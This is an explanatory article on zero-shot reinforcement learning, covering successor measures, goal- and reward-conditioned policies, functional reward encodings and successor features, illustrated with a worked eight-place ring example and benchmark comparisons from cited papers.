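# Zero-shot reinforcement learning: agents whose reward function is revealed only at deployment

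## What it means for a reward to arrive only at deployment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a video game, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually, a designer chooses the reward before training starts, and the agent becomes good at that one task. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns about an environment without being given a task. Someone then supplies a reward, and the agent has to act well on it immediately, without further training.

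In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) asked whether one can learn and store a compact object that, for any reward function specified later, gives the best way to act with very little extra computation. Since about 2023, researchers have called agents built around such an object "behavioural foundation models", by analogy with language models that are trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the name reflects the variety of tasks one such agent can perform, including tracking a reference movement, reaching a goal, maximising a reward and following an instruction. Judging whether one agent can serve literally any reward requires a few definitions.

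### States, rewards and values

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. At each step, the agent picks an *action* and the environment moves to a new state. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. A *reward function*, written r, assigns a number to each state (or to each state and action). In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) states the field's convention that a reward function defines a task, so assigning different numbers to the same states creates a different task in the same environment.

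An agent receives a reward at each step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally just by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

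A small environment can show the mechanics. Eight places, numbered 0 to 7, lie in a ring. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and its actions always succeed. Each step earns the reward of the place the agent reaches, and the discount is 0.5. An agent that steps from place 0 to place 1 therefore collects r(1) at full weight, the next reward at half weight and the one after at a quarter. Researchers normally use a discount much closer to 1, but 0.5 keeps the sums short.

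### The two phases

Most later work adopts the definition in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023). In the first phase, the agent receives a fixed log of reward-free transitions, each a triple of state, action and next state, and uses them to compute a compact representation of the environment. In the second phase, somebody specifies a reward function, and the agent must use the representation to produce a good policy immediately, with only elementary computations and no further planning or learning.

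On the ring, "place 0, right, place 1" is one such triple, and a log with all 24 combinations of place and action would describe the environment completely. Real logs are never this complete. Touati and colleagues barred the agent from gathering its own data so that they could test learning methods separately from exploration methods. The agent therefore depends on the log's *coverage*, meaning how fully it includes the states and actions that a later task needs. Their standard of success allows for this by asking that the zero-shot policy ideally do about as well as an ordinary agent trained on the same log with that task's rewards added. Because the standard is relative, a zero-shot agent that fails on a poor log may still look good if the ordinary agent fails too.

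The "zero" in "zero-shot" refers to the number of training steps on the new task, so the agent may still see examples of the reward. Touati and colleagues allow the reward to be specified in two ways. The agent may receive an explicit function, such as 1 at a known goal and 0 elsewhere, which they call truly zero-shot. Or it may receive sample states with their rewards and have to estimate the function from them, which they call "few-shot, zero-planning". Most of their experiments used samples, with 10,000 per task, and only the maze tasks gave the agent the goal directly.

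### Separating the environment from the reward

What could an agent usefully learn before it has a task? A good answer is where each policy leads. Fix a policy π, a starting state s and a first action a. The *successor measure* M gives, for every state x, the discounted count of future visits to x:

M(s, a, x) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ = x), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Nothing in this formula mentions reward. Yet the Q-value follows from it at once, because a discounted sum of rewards is just each state's reward times the discounted number of visits to that state. Written with M as a table of numbers and r as a column:

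Q = M r

On the ring, an agent starting from place 0 can follow the policy "go right to place 2 and stay". Its first step reaches place 1 with weight 1. Its second reaches place 2 with weight 1/2, and the agent then stays there, adding 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so place 2 gets a total weight of 1. All other places get 0. For any reward r, the value of this policy from place 0 is therefore r(1) + r(2). The opposite policy, which goes left the long way round to place 2 and stays, spreads its weight over six places.

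| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, going right to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, going left to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the reward that arrives is 1 at place 2 and 0 elsewhere. Going right then scores 1 and going left scores 1/16. If the reward also puts −3 on place 1, going right scores −2 and going left still scores 1/16. Going left, the long way round, is now the best policy, and neither row of the table had to change to show this.

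Conventions for M differ slightly between papers. Touati and Ollivier start the count at the present state and action, so place 0 would get weight 1 and places 1 and 2 would get 1/2 each. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) starts there too but multiplies every weight by 1 − γ, so the weights sum to 1 and M becomes a probability distribution over future state-action pairs. Both conventions keep the environment separate from the reward.

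Each policy has its own M. Q = M r gives that policy's values for any reward with one multiplication, but it does not by itself find the best policy for a reward, because the best policy, and therefore its M, changes with the reward.

### Preparing for every reward, and how much computation counts as none

Touati and colleagues point out that zero-shot reinforcement learning is easy if one ignores practicality. One could list every possible reward function, up to some precision, and learn the best policy for each in advance. For the eight-place ring, with eleven permitted reward levels per place, the list has 11⁸ entries, about 214 million. With a hundred places it has 11¹⁰⁰, a 105-digit number. A robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states, and even a coarse grid over them makes the list too long to work through.

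The list is also wasteful, since many rewards share a best policy. The ring has only 3⁸ = 6,561 policies that assign one fixed action to each place, and for any reward at least one of them is optimal. So an agent could store 6,561 successor measures, multiply each by the new reward and pick the policy with the highest value. This works on the ring, but a hundred places would give 3¹⁰⁰ policies, which is too many to store. Any method that scales has to exploit the relations between tasks. Touati and colleagues give the example that learning to get from a to c is not independent of learning to get from a to b and from b to c.

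An agent that stores its policies and searches them once the reward is known does no new learning, but it does perform thousands of multiplications. The definition of zero-shot allows "elementary computations", which is too vague to settle whether this search qualifies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sharper notion, *instant extraction*, which requires that the computation needed to produce the policy not grow with the number of policies the representation encodes. The search through 6,561 successor measures fails this test, but a function that takes the reward, or a short code for it, as an input and returns the policy directly passes. Forward-backward representations, one of the main families of methods, pass in this way because they label each policy with the reward it is best for.

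Di Ventura and colleagues do not rule out every method that fails the test of instant extraction. Searching among policies already in the representation selects a behaviour without creating a new one, and researchers commonly accept some methods of this kind as zero-shot. Instant extraction is therefore the strict end of a scale, with less clear cases beyond it. This seems right, since no single limit on the number of operations would suit every method.

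Definitions also differ on how good the resulting policy must be. Di Ventura and colleagues state the objective as finding an optimal policy for every reward in the test distribution. Zheng and colleagues apply the term "zero-shot" to any method that adapts to a reward without updating its neural networks, whether or not the resulting behaviour is optimal. Under their definition, readers can't infer from the label how well the policy performs.

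### Settings that look similar

*Fine-tuning* continues training after the reward arrives, so an agent that needs it to perform well has not solved the zero-shot problem. It is still easy to combine with zero-shot methods. Touati and Ollivier describe a correction term for the Q-values that starts at zero and is learned from actual rewards, although their experiments did not need it. Zheng and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an optional later step that starts from the zero-shot policy.

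*Planning with a world model* also separates environment from reward. A world model predicts one step ahead (right from place 0 leads to place 1), and a planner chains these predictions to search for actions that do well on the given reward. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning from the definition for the same reason as fine-tuning: both produce policies that the learned representation did not already contain. This does not show that planning works worse. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compares the approaches on reward-free logs of varying quality. Reinforcement learning without a model excelled when good data was abundant. Planning with a learned dynamics model did better on new environment layouts, on joining up pieces of separate trajectories, and when data was scarce. If the agent has time to compute after the reward arrives, there is no reason to exclude planning.

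*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from its own experience there, typically over several episodes. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from zero-shot reinforcement learning by who collects the reward data. A meta-learner gathers a small amount itself while it acts, whereas a standard zero-shot agent needs a large reward-labelled dataset before it starts. Grigsby and colleagues remark that this requirement makes the standard zero-shot agent unsuited to "zero-shot generalization" in the usual sense of doing well on a first attempt with no prior data. Rupf and colleagues have narrowed the gap by showing that a behavioural foundation model can also infer its task online.

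The two fields also differ in what may change. Jeen illustrates this with a smart thermostat. Changing the target from 22 °C to 18 °C gives the agent a new task, while moving it from a house to an office building with the same target gives it new dynamics. Jeen counts both as zero-shot reinforcement learning, but the definition of Touati and colleagues covers only the new task. The restriction matters because an agent that adapts to new rewards may not cope with varied dynamics. Grigsby and colleagues tested behavioural foundation models on a grid of 81 coloured cells. With one fixed layout, the agents adapted to rewards that had not been used in training, but with several layouts in training, their performance collapsed. A simulated humanoid showed a milder form of the problem. When it tracked movements under familiar conditions, its joint-position error was 117.2 after training in one environment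 and 132.7 after training under varied wind and gravity. Under unfamiliar conditions, the agent with varied training did better, with an error of 151.6 against 194.7. The equation Q = M r shows why varied dynamics are a problem. A new reward changes r, which the agent can take as input, but a new environment changes M, and an agent that cannot tell which environment it is in averages its actions over all of them.

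### The two roles of a partner

*Zero-shot coordination* poses a nearly opposite problem to zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the agent trains on its reward from the beginning but does not know how its partner will behave. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, describe the aim as cooperation with independently trained partners without prior interaction. The usual formalisation, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) sets out, gives all players the same reward function. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents may fail to cooperate even with agents trained by the same algorithm from a different random seed.

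A partner can therefore matter to a deployed agent in two ways. The partner may be the person or agent whose reward the deployed agent serves. This partner need not be in the environment; their aims enter as r, and M stays as the agent learned it. A partner may also act beside the agent, perhaps with a reward of their own. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) argues that differing rewards are the realistic case even in cooperation, since partners who share a final objective will often have trained with different *reward shapings*, the weights on intermediate events that a designer adds to guide learning.

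A partner who acts in the environment changes M. If a second player stays on place 1 of the ring and two players cannot share a place, an agent that keeps trying to go right from place 0 never leaves it. The whole weight of 2 then falls on place 0, and the policy's score for "1 at place 2" drops from 1 to 0 even though the reward is unchanged. The agent could have learned the correct M if the second player was already there when the log was made. Otherwise, it will multiply the correct reward by an incorrect M. Often the same person supplies r and alters M. For example, someone may ask a kitchen robot for a cup, which supplies r, and then cross the room to fetch the milk, which alters M.

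## Policies conditioned on a goal or on a reward function

The formula Q = M r needs a separate successor measure for every policy. A more direct approach skips the successor measure and trains one network that takes a state, an action and a description of the reward, and outputs Q*(s, a, r), the Q-value under the best policy for that reward. Schaul and colleagues introduced such networks, which compute *universal value functions*, in 2015. Often a second network outputs the action itself, because searching for the highest-valued action is slow when actions vary continuously. Di Ventura and colleagues call these methods "direct", and all of them pass the test of instant extraction.

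On the ring, a reward is a list of eight numbers, and the network could take the whole list as input. A robot has infinitely many states, so its designer has to compress each reward into a short code, the *task vector* z. The methods below differ mainly in how they compress rewards and which rewards they train the network on.

### Goals as tasks

The simplest way to specify a task is with a single state. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the network takes a goal state g as an extra input, and the reward is 1 at g and 0 everywhere else. This reward is sparse, so an agent that has not yet learned to reach distant goals almost always receives zero reward.

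Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with *hindsight experience replay*. As *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains, the method takes an episode that missed its goal and adds copies of its transitions in which a state visited later in the episode replaces the goal. Suppose the agent starts at place 0 of the ring with place 4 as its goal, moves right twice and then stays. Relabelling the episode with place 2 changes the rewards:

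| Transition | Reward with goal 4 | Reward with goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| place 0, right, place 1 | 0 | 0 |
| place 1, right, place 2 | 0 | 1 |
| place 2, stay, place 2 | 0 | 1 |

The network then learns by the usual rule that an action's value is its reward plus γ times the best value at the next state. For goal 2, staying at place 2 is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Going right from place 1 is worth 1 + ½ · 2 = 2, and going right from place 0 is worth 0 + ½ · 2 = 1. So the agent has learned a route to place 2 from an episode that failed to reach place 4. Transitions in a reward-free log have no intended goal, and the trainer can pair each one with any goal. This turns the ring's 24 transitions into 192 training examples.

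*ARCHER* (2018) attributes the method's success to balancing successful and unsuccessful experiences. The paper also draws a parallel with hindsight bias in people, who overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Relabelling can introduce the same bias when actions have random effects. If "right" sometimes fails, relabelling makes place 2 a goal mostly in the episodes where the move worked, so the network overestimates how well the move works.

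### What a single goal leaves out

With the earlier reward of 1 at place 2 and −3 at place 1, an agent at place 0 scores better by going the long way round to place 2. An agent that receives "place 2" as its goal instead goes right, through place 1. A user could make the agent take the long way by setting place 5 as the goal and then switching to place 2, but then the user has done the planning.

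Combining the values of several goals does not help either. From place 0, the best value for goal 2 is 1 and the best value for goal 1 is 2. Adding them with weights 1 and −3 gives −5, but the best policy for the reward combined with the same weights earns 1/16. Values add up only when they are all for the same policy, and here each reward has a different best policy.

Reducing a reward function to one goal also loses graded preferences. Suppose place 3 gives a reward of 10 and place 7 gives 6. From place 0, going left to place 7 and staying there yields a return of 12, while going right to place 3 yields only 5 because the reward comes later. Any rule for choosing the goal has to weigh the size of each reward against its distance. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024) used the simplest possible rule for its goal-conditioned baseline, taking the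 highest-reward state in the log as the goal. On the ring, that rule picks place 3, the worse choice from place 0. On simulated robots, the baseline did significantly worse overall than the proposed method. This is a fair test of goal-reaching as a substitute for general rewards, although a cleverer rule for choosing goals might have narrowed the gap.

### Asking for an amount of reward

"Reward-conditioned policy" can mean two different things. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) uses the phrase for a policy that takes a desired *return*, the total reward over an episode, as an extra input. Training resembles relabelling. The trainer computes the return that each logged trajectory earned, and the network learns to imitate the logged actions given the state and that return, so even a poor trajectory is a correct example of how to earn a low return. At deployment,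 the user sets the desired return to a high value. Later sequence models such as the Decision Transformer (2021) work on the same principle and take the return still to be earned as part of the input at each step.

A policy conditioned on the requested return does not solve the zero-shot problem, because its input specifies how much reward to collect but not which states provide it. Suppose the training log records rewards for being at place 2. From place 0, the agent learns to go right when the requested return is 1 and to take the long way when it is 1/16. If the user now cares about place 5, requesting a high return still sends the agent to place 2. The method also needs rewards in the training log, which the zero-shot setting does not provide. The policy can handle a new reward function only if it takes an encoding of that function as input.

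### Weights on known objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning conditions a policy on a limited class of reward functions. The designer names a few objectives in advance, such as speed and low energy use, and the environment returns one reward for each. A user's preferences are a list of non-negative weights λ that add up to 1, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of the rewards. A single policy takes λ as an extra input, so a user can change the agent's priorities without retraining it.

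Suppose one objective on the ring gives a reward of 1 for being at place 2, and the other gives −1 for every move. Going right from place 0 takes two moves, discounted by 1 and 1/2, so the trip earns 1 on the first objective and −1.5 on the second. A well-trained policy makes the trip only if the weight on place 2 exceeds 0.6. No setting of the weights makes the agent avoid place 1, since neither objective includes a penalty for being there. A user also can't ask the agent to keep away from place 2, since weights can't be negative.

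*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) treats multi-objective learning as a special case of learning for arbitrary rewards. The method starts from a forward-backward agent, which learns a vector B(s) for each state and computes a reward's task vector z by averaging B(s) times the reward over sampled states. When the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, z equals a fixed matrix, with one column per objective, times the weight vector λ. With two objectives, z therefore stays in a two-dimensional subspace of a space that may have 300 dimensions. To train on a wider range of tasks, the method computes z from small random batches of experience. The sampling noise moves z off the subspace, so the agent also trains on tasks close to the ones users will request. The method also uses these noisy vectors to guide exploration and adds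 a loss that fits Q-values to the objectives' actual rewards.

The agents trained for 3 million steps on six simulated-robot tasks, with five random seeds each. The scores below are weighted returns averaged over uniformly drawn preferences. "Best rival" means the highest score among nine existing multi-objective methods.

| Task (number of objectives) | Chen and colleagues | Best rival | Original forward-backward agent |
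|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (2) | 7,690 | 6,850 | 1,260 |
| Walker (2) | 1,870 | 1,920 | 290 |
| Hopper (3) | 2,360 | 1,820 | 10 |
| Ant (3) | 3,430 | 1,810 | 10 |
| Humanoid (2) | 813 | 451 | 244 |
| Humanoid (5) | 1,110 | 720 | 550 |

The margins are mostly large, but one rival, PD-MORL, ran without a pretrained component that it normally has. With that component and several times as much data, it scored 3,590 on Ant. This agent sees the rewards of all its objectives during training, despite the term "reward-free" in the paper's title. Without the loss that uses those rewards, its score fell from 3,430 to −1,010 on Ant and from 2,360 to 330 on Hopper.

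Two further experiments test unfamiliar rewards more directly. In one, Chen and colleagues trained only on preferences that put all the weight on one objective, plus the equal mixture, and then tested on all preferences. Their agent's performance fell by about 4% on Hopper and 9% on Ant, and did not fall on the two-objective Humanoid. They report a notable decline for both rival methods they tested, but their numbers show both clearly declining only on Hopper. On Ant, one fell from 1,810 to 490 while the other improved from 1,290 to 1,690, and on Humanoid neither changed much. The good result for their own agent is therefore clearer than its advantage over the rivals.

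In the other experiment, the agent trained on Hopper with forward speed and energy use as its objectives, and the test reward also included jump height. A policy that takes only λ has no input for a new objective, but this agent could compute a task vector for the new reward. It scored 1,770, compared with 20 for the original forward-backward agent and 2,360 for an agent trained on all three objectives. Some of the 1,770 comes from speed and energy, which the agent had trained on, so the score overstates how well it handles jumping alone.

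### Encoding the reward function itself

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces Functional Reward Encoding (FRE), which describes a reward function by examples of the rewards it assigns instead of using a list of named objectives.

1. Draw a random reward function r from a mixture of three families in equal shares. Goal rewards are −1 at every step until the agent reaches a random state from the log. Linear rewards multiply the numbers that describe the state by random weights, many of them set to zero. Network rewards are the output of a small neural network with random weights.
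2. Draw states at random from the log and compute the reward of each.
3. Feed the state-reward pairs to a transformer, which treats them as an unordered set and outputs a probability distribution over task vectors. Draw z from it.
4. Give z to a second network, the decoder, along with *different* states from the log, and have it predict their rewards. Train both networks together on the prediction error.
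5. Once the error stops falling, freeze the encoder. Then train a policy and its value functions on freshly drawn rewards, with z as an extra input, using a standard algorithm for learning from logs.

Steps 3 and 4 maximise

Σₖ log q(r(sₖ) | sₖ, z) − β · KL( p(z | pairs) ‖ N(0, I) )

where the sum runs over the decoder's states. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second penalises the encoder for moving its distribution p away from a standard normal distribution, with β setting the strength, and so pushes it to keep only information that helps prediction. Frans and colleagues freeze the encoder because otherwise the same reward would keep changing its code while the policy was learning to respond to it.

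At deployment, the user supplies 32 states with their rewards, the encoder turns them into z, and the policy acts. The reward does not have to be a weighted sum of features, but the agent's behavior depends on which states the user supplies. If the states are drawn at random from the log and a forbidden region makes up 1% of it, there is about a 72% chance that none of them falls inside the region, and the encoder then receives no information about it.

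Frans and colleagues tested FRE on a four-legged robot in a maze, two simulated walking bodies and a robot arm in a kitchen. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are averages over five seeds. The goal-conditioned agent has no score on tasks that are not specified as a goal.

| Task | FRE | Forward-backward | Successor features | Goal-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: reach a goal | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
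| Maze: move in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Cheetah: reach a goal | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Cheetah: velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 | – |
| Walker: velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 | – |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 |
| All tasks | 57 | 24 | 18 | – |

FRE has by far the best average, even though it received 32 reward samples and the forward-backward and successor-feature agents received 5,120. But it lost clearly to the forward-backward agent on both velocity tasks, and to the goal-conditioned agent on the cheetah's goals. Part of the gap may also come from the implementation, because FRE and the goal-conditioned agent shared one codebase and network structure, while the other two ran on earlier code with a different underlying learning algorithm.

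### Directions as tasks

Park and colleagues chose a geometric code. They first learn a function φ that places every state at a point in space so that the distance between two points equals the smallest number of steps between the two states:

d*(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

They call φ a *Hilbert representation*, after the mathematical term for a space with both distances and angles. To learn it, they train a goal-conditioned value function on relabelled goals and force its output to have the form −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖. They then train a policy on *directional* rewards,

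r(s, z, s′) = ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), z⟩

which pay the agent for moving in the direction of a randomly drawn unit vector z. To reach a goal at deployment, the agent sets z to point from its present position to the goal's. For a general reward, it finds the z whose directional reward best fits the supplied samples by least squares, and follows that direction.

This can fail on the ring, which has no exact map. Places 0 and 4 are 4 steps apart both ways round, so an exact map would have to put both routes on the same straight line of length 4. Places 2 and 6 would then land on the same midpoint, although they are 4 steps apart. A regular octagon with sides of length 1 is a natural approximation, but it puts opposite places only 2.6 apart. Park and colleagues prove that following the direction to a goal is optimal if every distance in the map is off by less than a quarter of a step, whereas the octagon's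 distance between opposite places is off by about 1.4 steps. They also acknowledge that distances in the map are symmetric, while a journey may take longer in one direction than in the other.

A direction z can be fitted to a reward of 1 at place 2 and −3 at place 1, using the version of the reward from their zero-shot experiments, which measures how far a state lies from the centre in direction z. The large penalty dominates the fit, and the best direction points closest to place 5. The agent goes left from place 0 to place 5 and stays there. It earns 0, because it avoids the penalty but never collects the reward at place 2. A real agent would use more than two dimensions, but with any fixed number, the fit distorts some rewards.

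The method still had the best overall score when Park and colleagues compared nine methods on benchmark rewards, using four simulated robots with four tasks, four logs and four seeds for each. On goal-reaching in a large maze, it scored 46.0, compared with 56.0 for a goal-conditioned specialist and 0.0 for a forward-backward agent. In an even larger maze, it scored 21.2 and the specialist scored 40.8. Adding a search for intermediate waypoints raised the method's score to 59.2, but that search is planning at test time, so 21.2 is the fairer figure for a zero-shot agent. Park and Levine also co-wrote the FRE paper, so the two reports of forward-backward agents scoring zero on maze goals are not independent.

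### Dependence on the rewards used in training

In all these methods, a network learns values for the sampled training rewards and has to generalise to the rest, with no guarantee that it does so correctly. Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends critically on how well the chosen distribution of training rewards covers plausible tasks. Training on every kind of reward at once doesn't solve this. Frans and colleagues note that completely random reward functions can't be compressed, because if each state's reward is independent of the others, 32 samples reveal nothing about the remaining states. Similarly, Park and colleagues point out that any finite code has to favour some tasks at the expense of others.

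The experiments support this. When Chen and colleagues returned to drawing task vectors from a normal distribution and changed nothing else in their method, the score on Ant fell from 3,430 to 1,230. Frans and colleagues trained a separate FRE agent on each subset of their three reward families, all with the same training budget. The agent trained on all three had the highest total score, even though it practised on a third as many goals as the goals-only agent, so variety seems to help, at least among these families.

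Frans and colleagues call their mixture "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether a best general choice exists, which is partly a theoretical question. They also show that a designer who knows something about the coming tasks can add suitable rewards to the mixture, such as random functions of position or velocity alone. This is sensible engineering, but it gives the agent some information about its tasks in advance.

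## Successor features

A network that learns Q*(s, a, r) directly has to learn from examples how values change with the reward. For a fixed policy this is unnecessary, because Q = M r gives the exact relationship. *Successor features* build that equation into the agent. The agent learns how policies move it through the environment, in a form compact enough for a robot, and the reward is represented by a short list of weights.

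### From counting places to counting features

In 1993, Dayan introduced the *successor representation*, which is the successor measure for an environment with finitely many states. A robot would need infinitely many visit counts. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with discounted sums of a few *features*, numbers that describe each state. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features φ:

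r(s′) = φ(s′) · w

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The features may also depend on the action and the previous state. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable while prices vary. The features are the quantities of each good and the weights w are the prices, so a price change alters only w.

The successor features ψ of a policy π are the features it is expected to meet, added up with the usual discount:

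ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Multiplying by w turns every φ into a reward, which gives the Q-value as an inner product:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose one feature on the ring equals 1 at place 1 and another equals 1 at place 2. From place 0, going right to place 2 has successor features (1, 1), and going left the long way to place 2 has (0, 1/16). The reward with −3 at place 1 and 1 at place 2 has weights (−3, 1), so the two routes score −2 and 1/16, as before.

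Assuming that rewards are linear in the features isn't restrictive for a single reward, since the designer could use that reward as the only feature. It becomes restrictive when a few features have to represent many rewards. With one feature per state, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the features can represent every reward that depends on the state, and ψ is Dayan's successor representation.

Successor features obey a *Bellman equation*, which links the prediction at one state to the prediction at the next:

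ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s′) + γ ψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

This is the standard rule for Q-values with features in place of the reward, so any algorithm that learns Q-values can learn ψ. On the ring, staying at place 2 gives ψ = (0, 1) + ½ψ, so ψ = (0, 2). Going right from place 1 also gives (0, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (0, 2), and going right from place 0 gives (1, 0) + ½(0, 2) = (1, 1).

When a reward arrives as samples, the agent finds the weights by linear regression:

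w = argmin E[ (r(s) − φ(s) · w)² ] = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r]

With d features, this means solving d linear equations, which easily counts as an elementary computation.

### Combining stored policies

An agent also has to find a good policy for the new weights. Barreto and colleagues proposed *generalised policy improvement*. The agent stores the successor features of several policies, perhaps learned for earlier tasks. When w arrives, it computes Qᵢ(s, a) for each stored policy πᵢ, and in every state it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

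π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The policy with the highest value can differ from state to state, so the combined policy can behave in ways that no stored policy does. Suppose the agent on the ring has stored two policies, "always go right" and "always stay". There is one feature per place, and the new reward is 1 at place 2. Each cell shows the Q-value under "always go right" first and under "always stay" second.

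| Place | Q-values of going right | Q-values of staying | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0 | right |
| 1 | 1.00, 2 | 0.50, 0 | right |
| 2 | 0.01, 0 | 1.00, 2 | stay |

Going left is never best in these three places. From place 0, "always go right" earns 0.50, because it passes through place 2 and comes back only after a full lap. "Always stay" earns 0. The combined policy goes to place 2 and stays there, which earns 1, the best possible return.

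Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than any stored one. Write Qmax(s, a) for the largest of the Qᵢ(s, a). An outline of the argument:

1. Let the agent take action a in state s, choose its next action by the combined rule, and count everything afterwards at Qmax.
2. The rule picks the action with the largest Qmax. So the total is at least what the agent would get by choosing πᵢ's action at the next state and continuing with πᵢ, which is Qᵢ(s, a).
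3. This holds for every i, so one step of the combined rule is worth at least Qmax(s, a).
4. Extending the rule to a second step, a third and so on never lowers the total. In the limit, the agent follows the combined policy throughout, so that policy's Q-value is at least Qmax.

If every stored Q-value may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). This is 4ε on the ring, where γ = 0.5, but 200ε when γ = 0.99.

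The combined rule is never worse than the stored policies, but it can still be far from optimal because it looks only one action beyond what they do. Suppose the reward is at place 7 and the agent starts at place 1. Two steps left would bring it to the reward, for a return of 1. But neither stored policy ever moves left, so after one step left each would either stop at place 0 or turn back. Going right therefore has the highest Q-value, and the agent travels six steps round the ring for a return of 1/16.

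### A policy for every list of weights

Storing more policies helps, but each one adds to the search at deployment. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, trained one network to cover a whole family of policies. The network needs a label for each policy, and they used the weights of a reward for which the policy is optimal. The task vector z thus describes both a reward and a way of acting:

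π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, z) · z, where ψ(s, a, z) are the successor features of π_z

The definition is circular, since the policy depends on ψ and ψ depends on the policy. Training handles this as ordinary Q-learning does. The trainer draws a random z and a logged transition, finds the action π_z would take at the next state, and moves ψ(s, a, z) towards φ(s′) + γψ(s′, π_z(s′), z). Touati and colleagues found that performance improved when they fitted only the number ψ · z, which is all the policy uses. Evaluating π_z on a different reward, as generalised policy improvement does, still requires the full vector ψ.

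At deployment, the agent runs the regression, sets z to the resulting weights and acts. If training has succeeded exactly, this policy is optimal for every reward in the *span* of the features, meaning every weighted sum of them. To see why, suppose r = φ · w. The regression then returns w (provided no feature is redundant), and ψ(s, a, w) · w is the true Q-value of π_w for this reward. By definition, π_w takes the action that maximises this Q-value. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own Q-values can't be improved in any state, so π_w is optimal. This guarantee doesn't cover rewards outside the span, though weaker bounds exist for them.

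Borsa and colleagues also combine the two approaches in one agent, which can apply generalised policy improvement to any set of task vectors. If the set contains only the new task's weights, the agent behaves like a network trained on Q*(s, a, r). If it contains the training tasks, the result is the stored-policy method. Their bound on the lost value has one term for the distance between the new weights and the nearest vector in the set, and another for errors in the learned ψ. Including the new weights removes the distance term, but the agent then relies on ψ at a task vector it may never have trained on.

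Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off in a grid world of four connected rooms with 104 cells, small enough to compute each error exactly. Each feature indicated a block of cells, so adding features made the blocks smaller and described the reward more accurately. With a fixed number of stored policies, adding features increased the loss from having too few policies to choose from. Universal successor features avoided that loss, but their error in ψ was markedly larger and also grew as features were added. The total errors remained comparable.

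### Two features for eight goals

One feature per place would let the ring agent reach any goal, at the price of eight features. Touati and colleagues point out that two are enough on a ring of any size. For eight places:

φ(s) = ( cos(πs/4), sin(πs/4) )

These are the coordinates of the places when they sit evenly on a circle. Suppose the goal is place g, so the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If all eight places are equally common in the samples, E[φφᵀ] is half the identity matrix and E[φ r] is φ(g)/8. The regression therefore gives z = φ(g)/4, an arrow pointing at the goal. For goal 2, z is (0, 0.25), and the fitted reward φ(s) · z looks like this:

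| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.18 |

The fitted reward is a poor approximation that leaves three quarters of the squared reward unexplained, but it still gives an optimal policy. It depends only on the distance to place 2, the goal, and falls as that distance grows. An agent that takes the shorter way there and then stays is as close to the goal as it can be at every step, so it maximises every term of the discounted sum. The same behaviour is optimal for the true reward.

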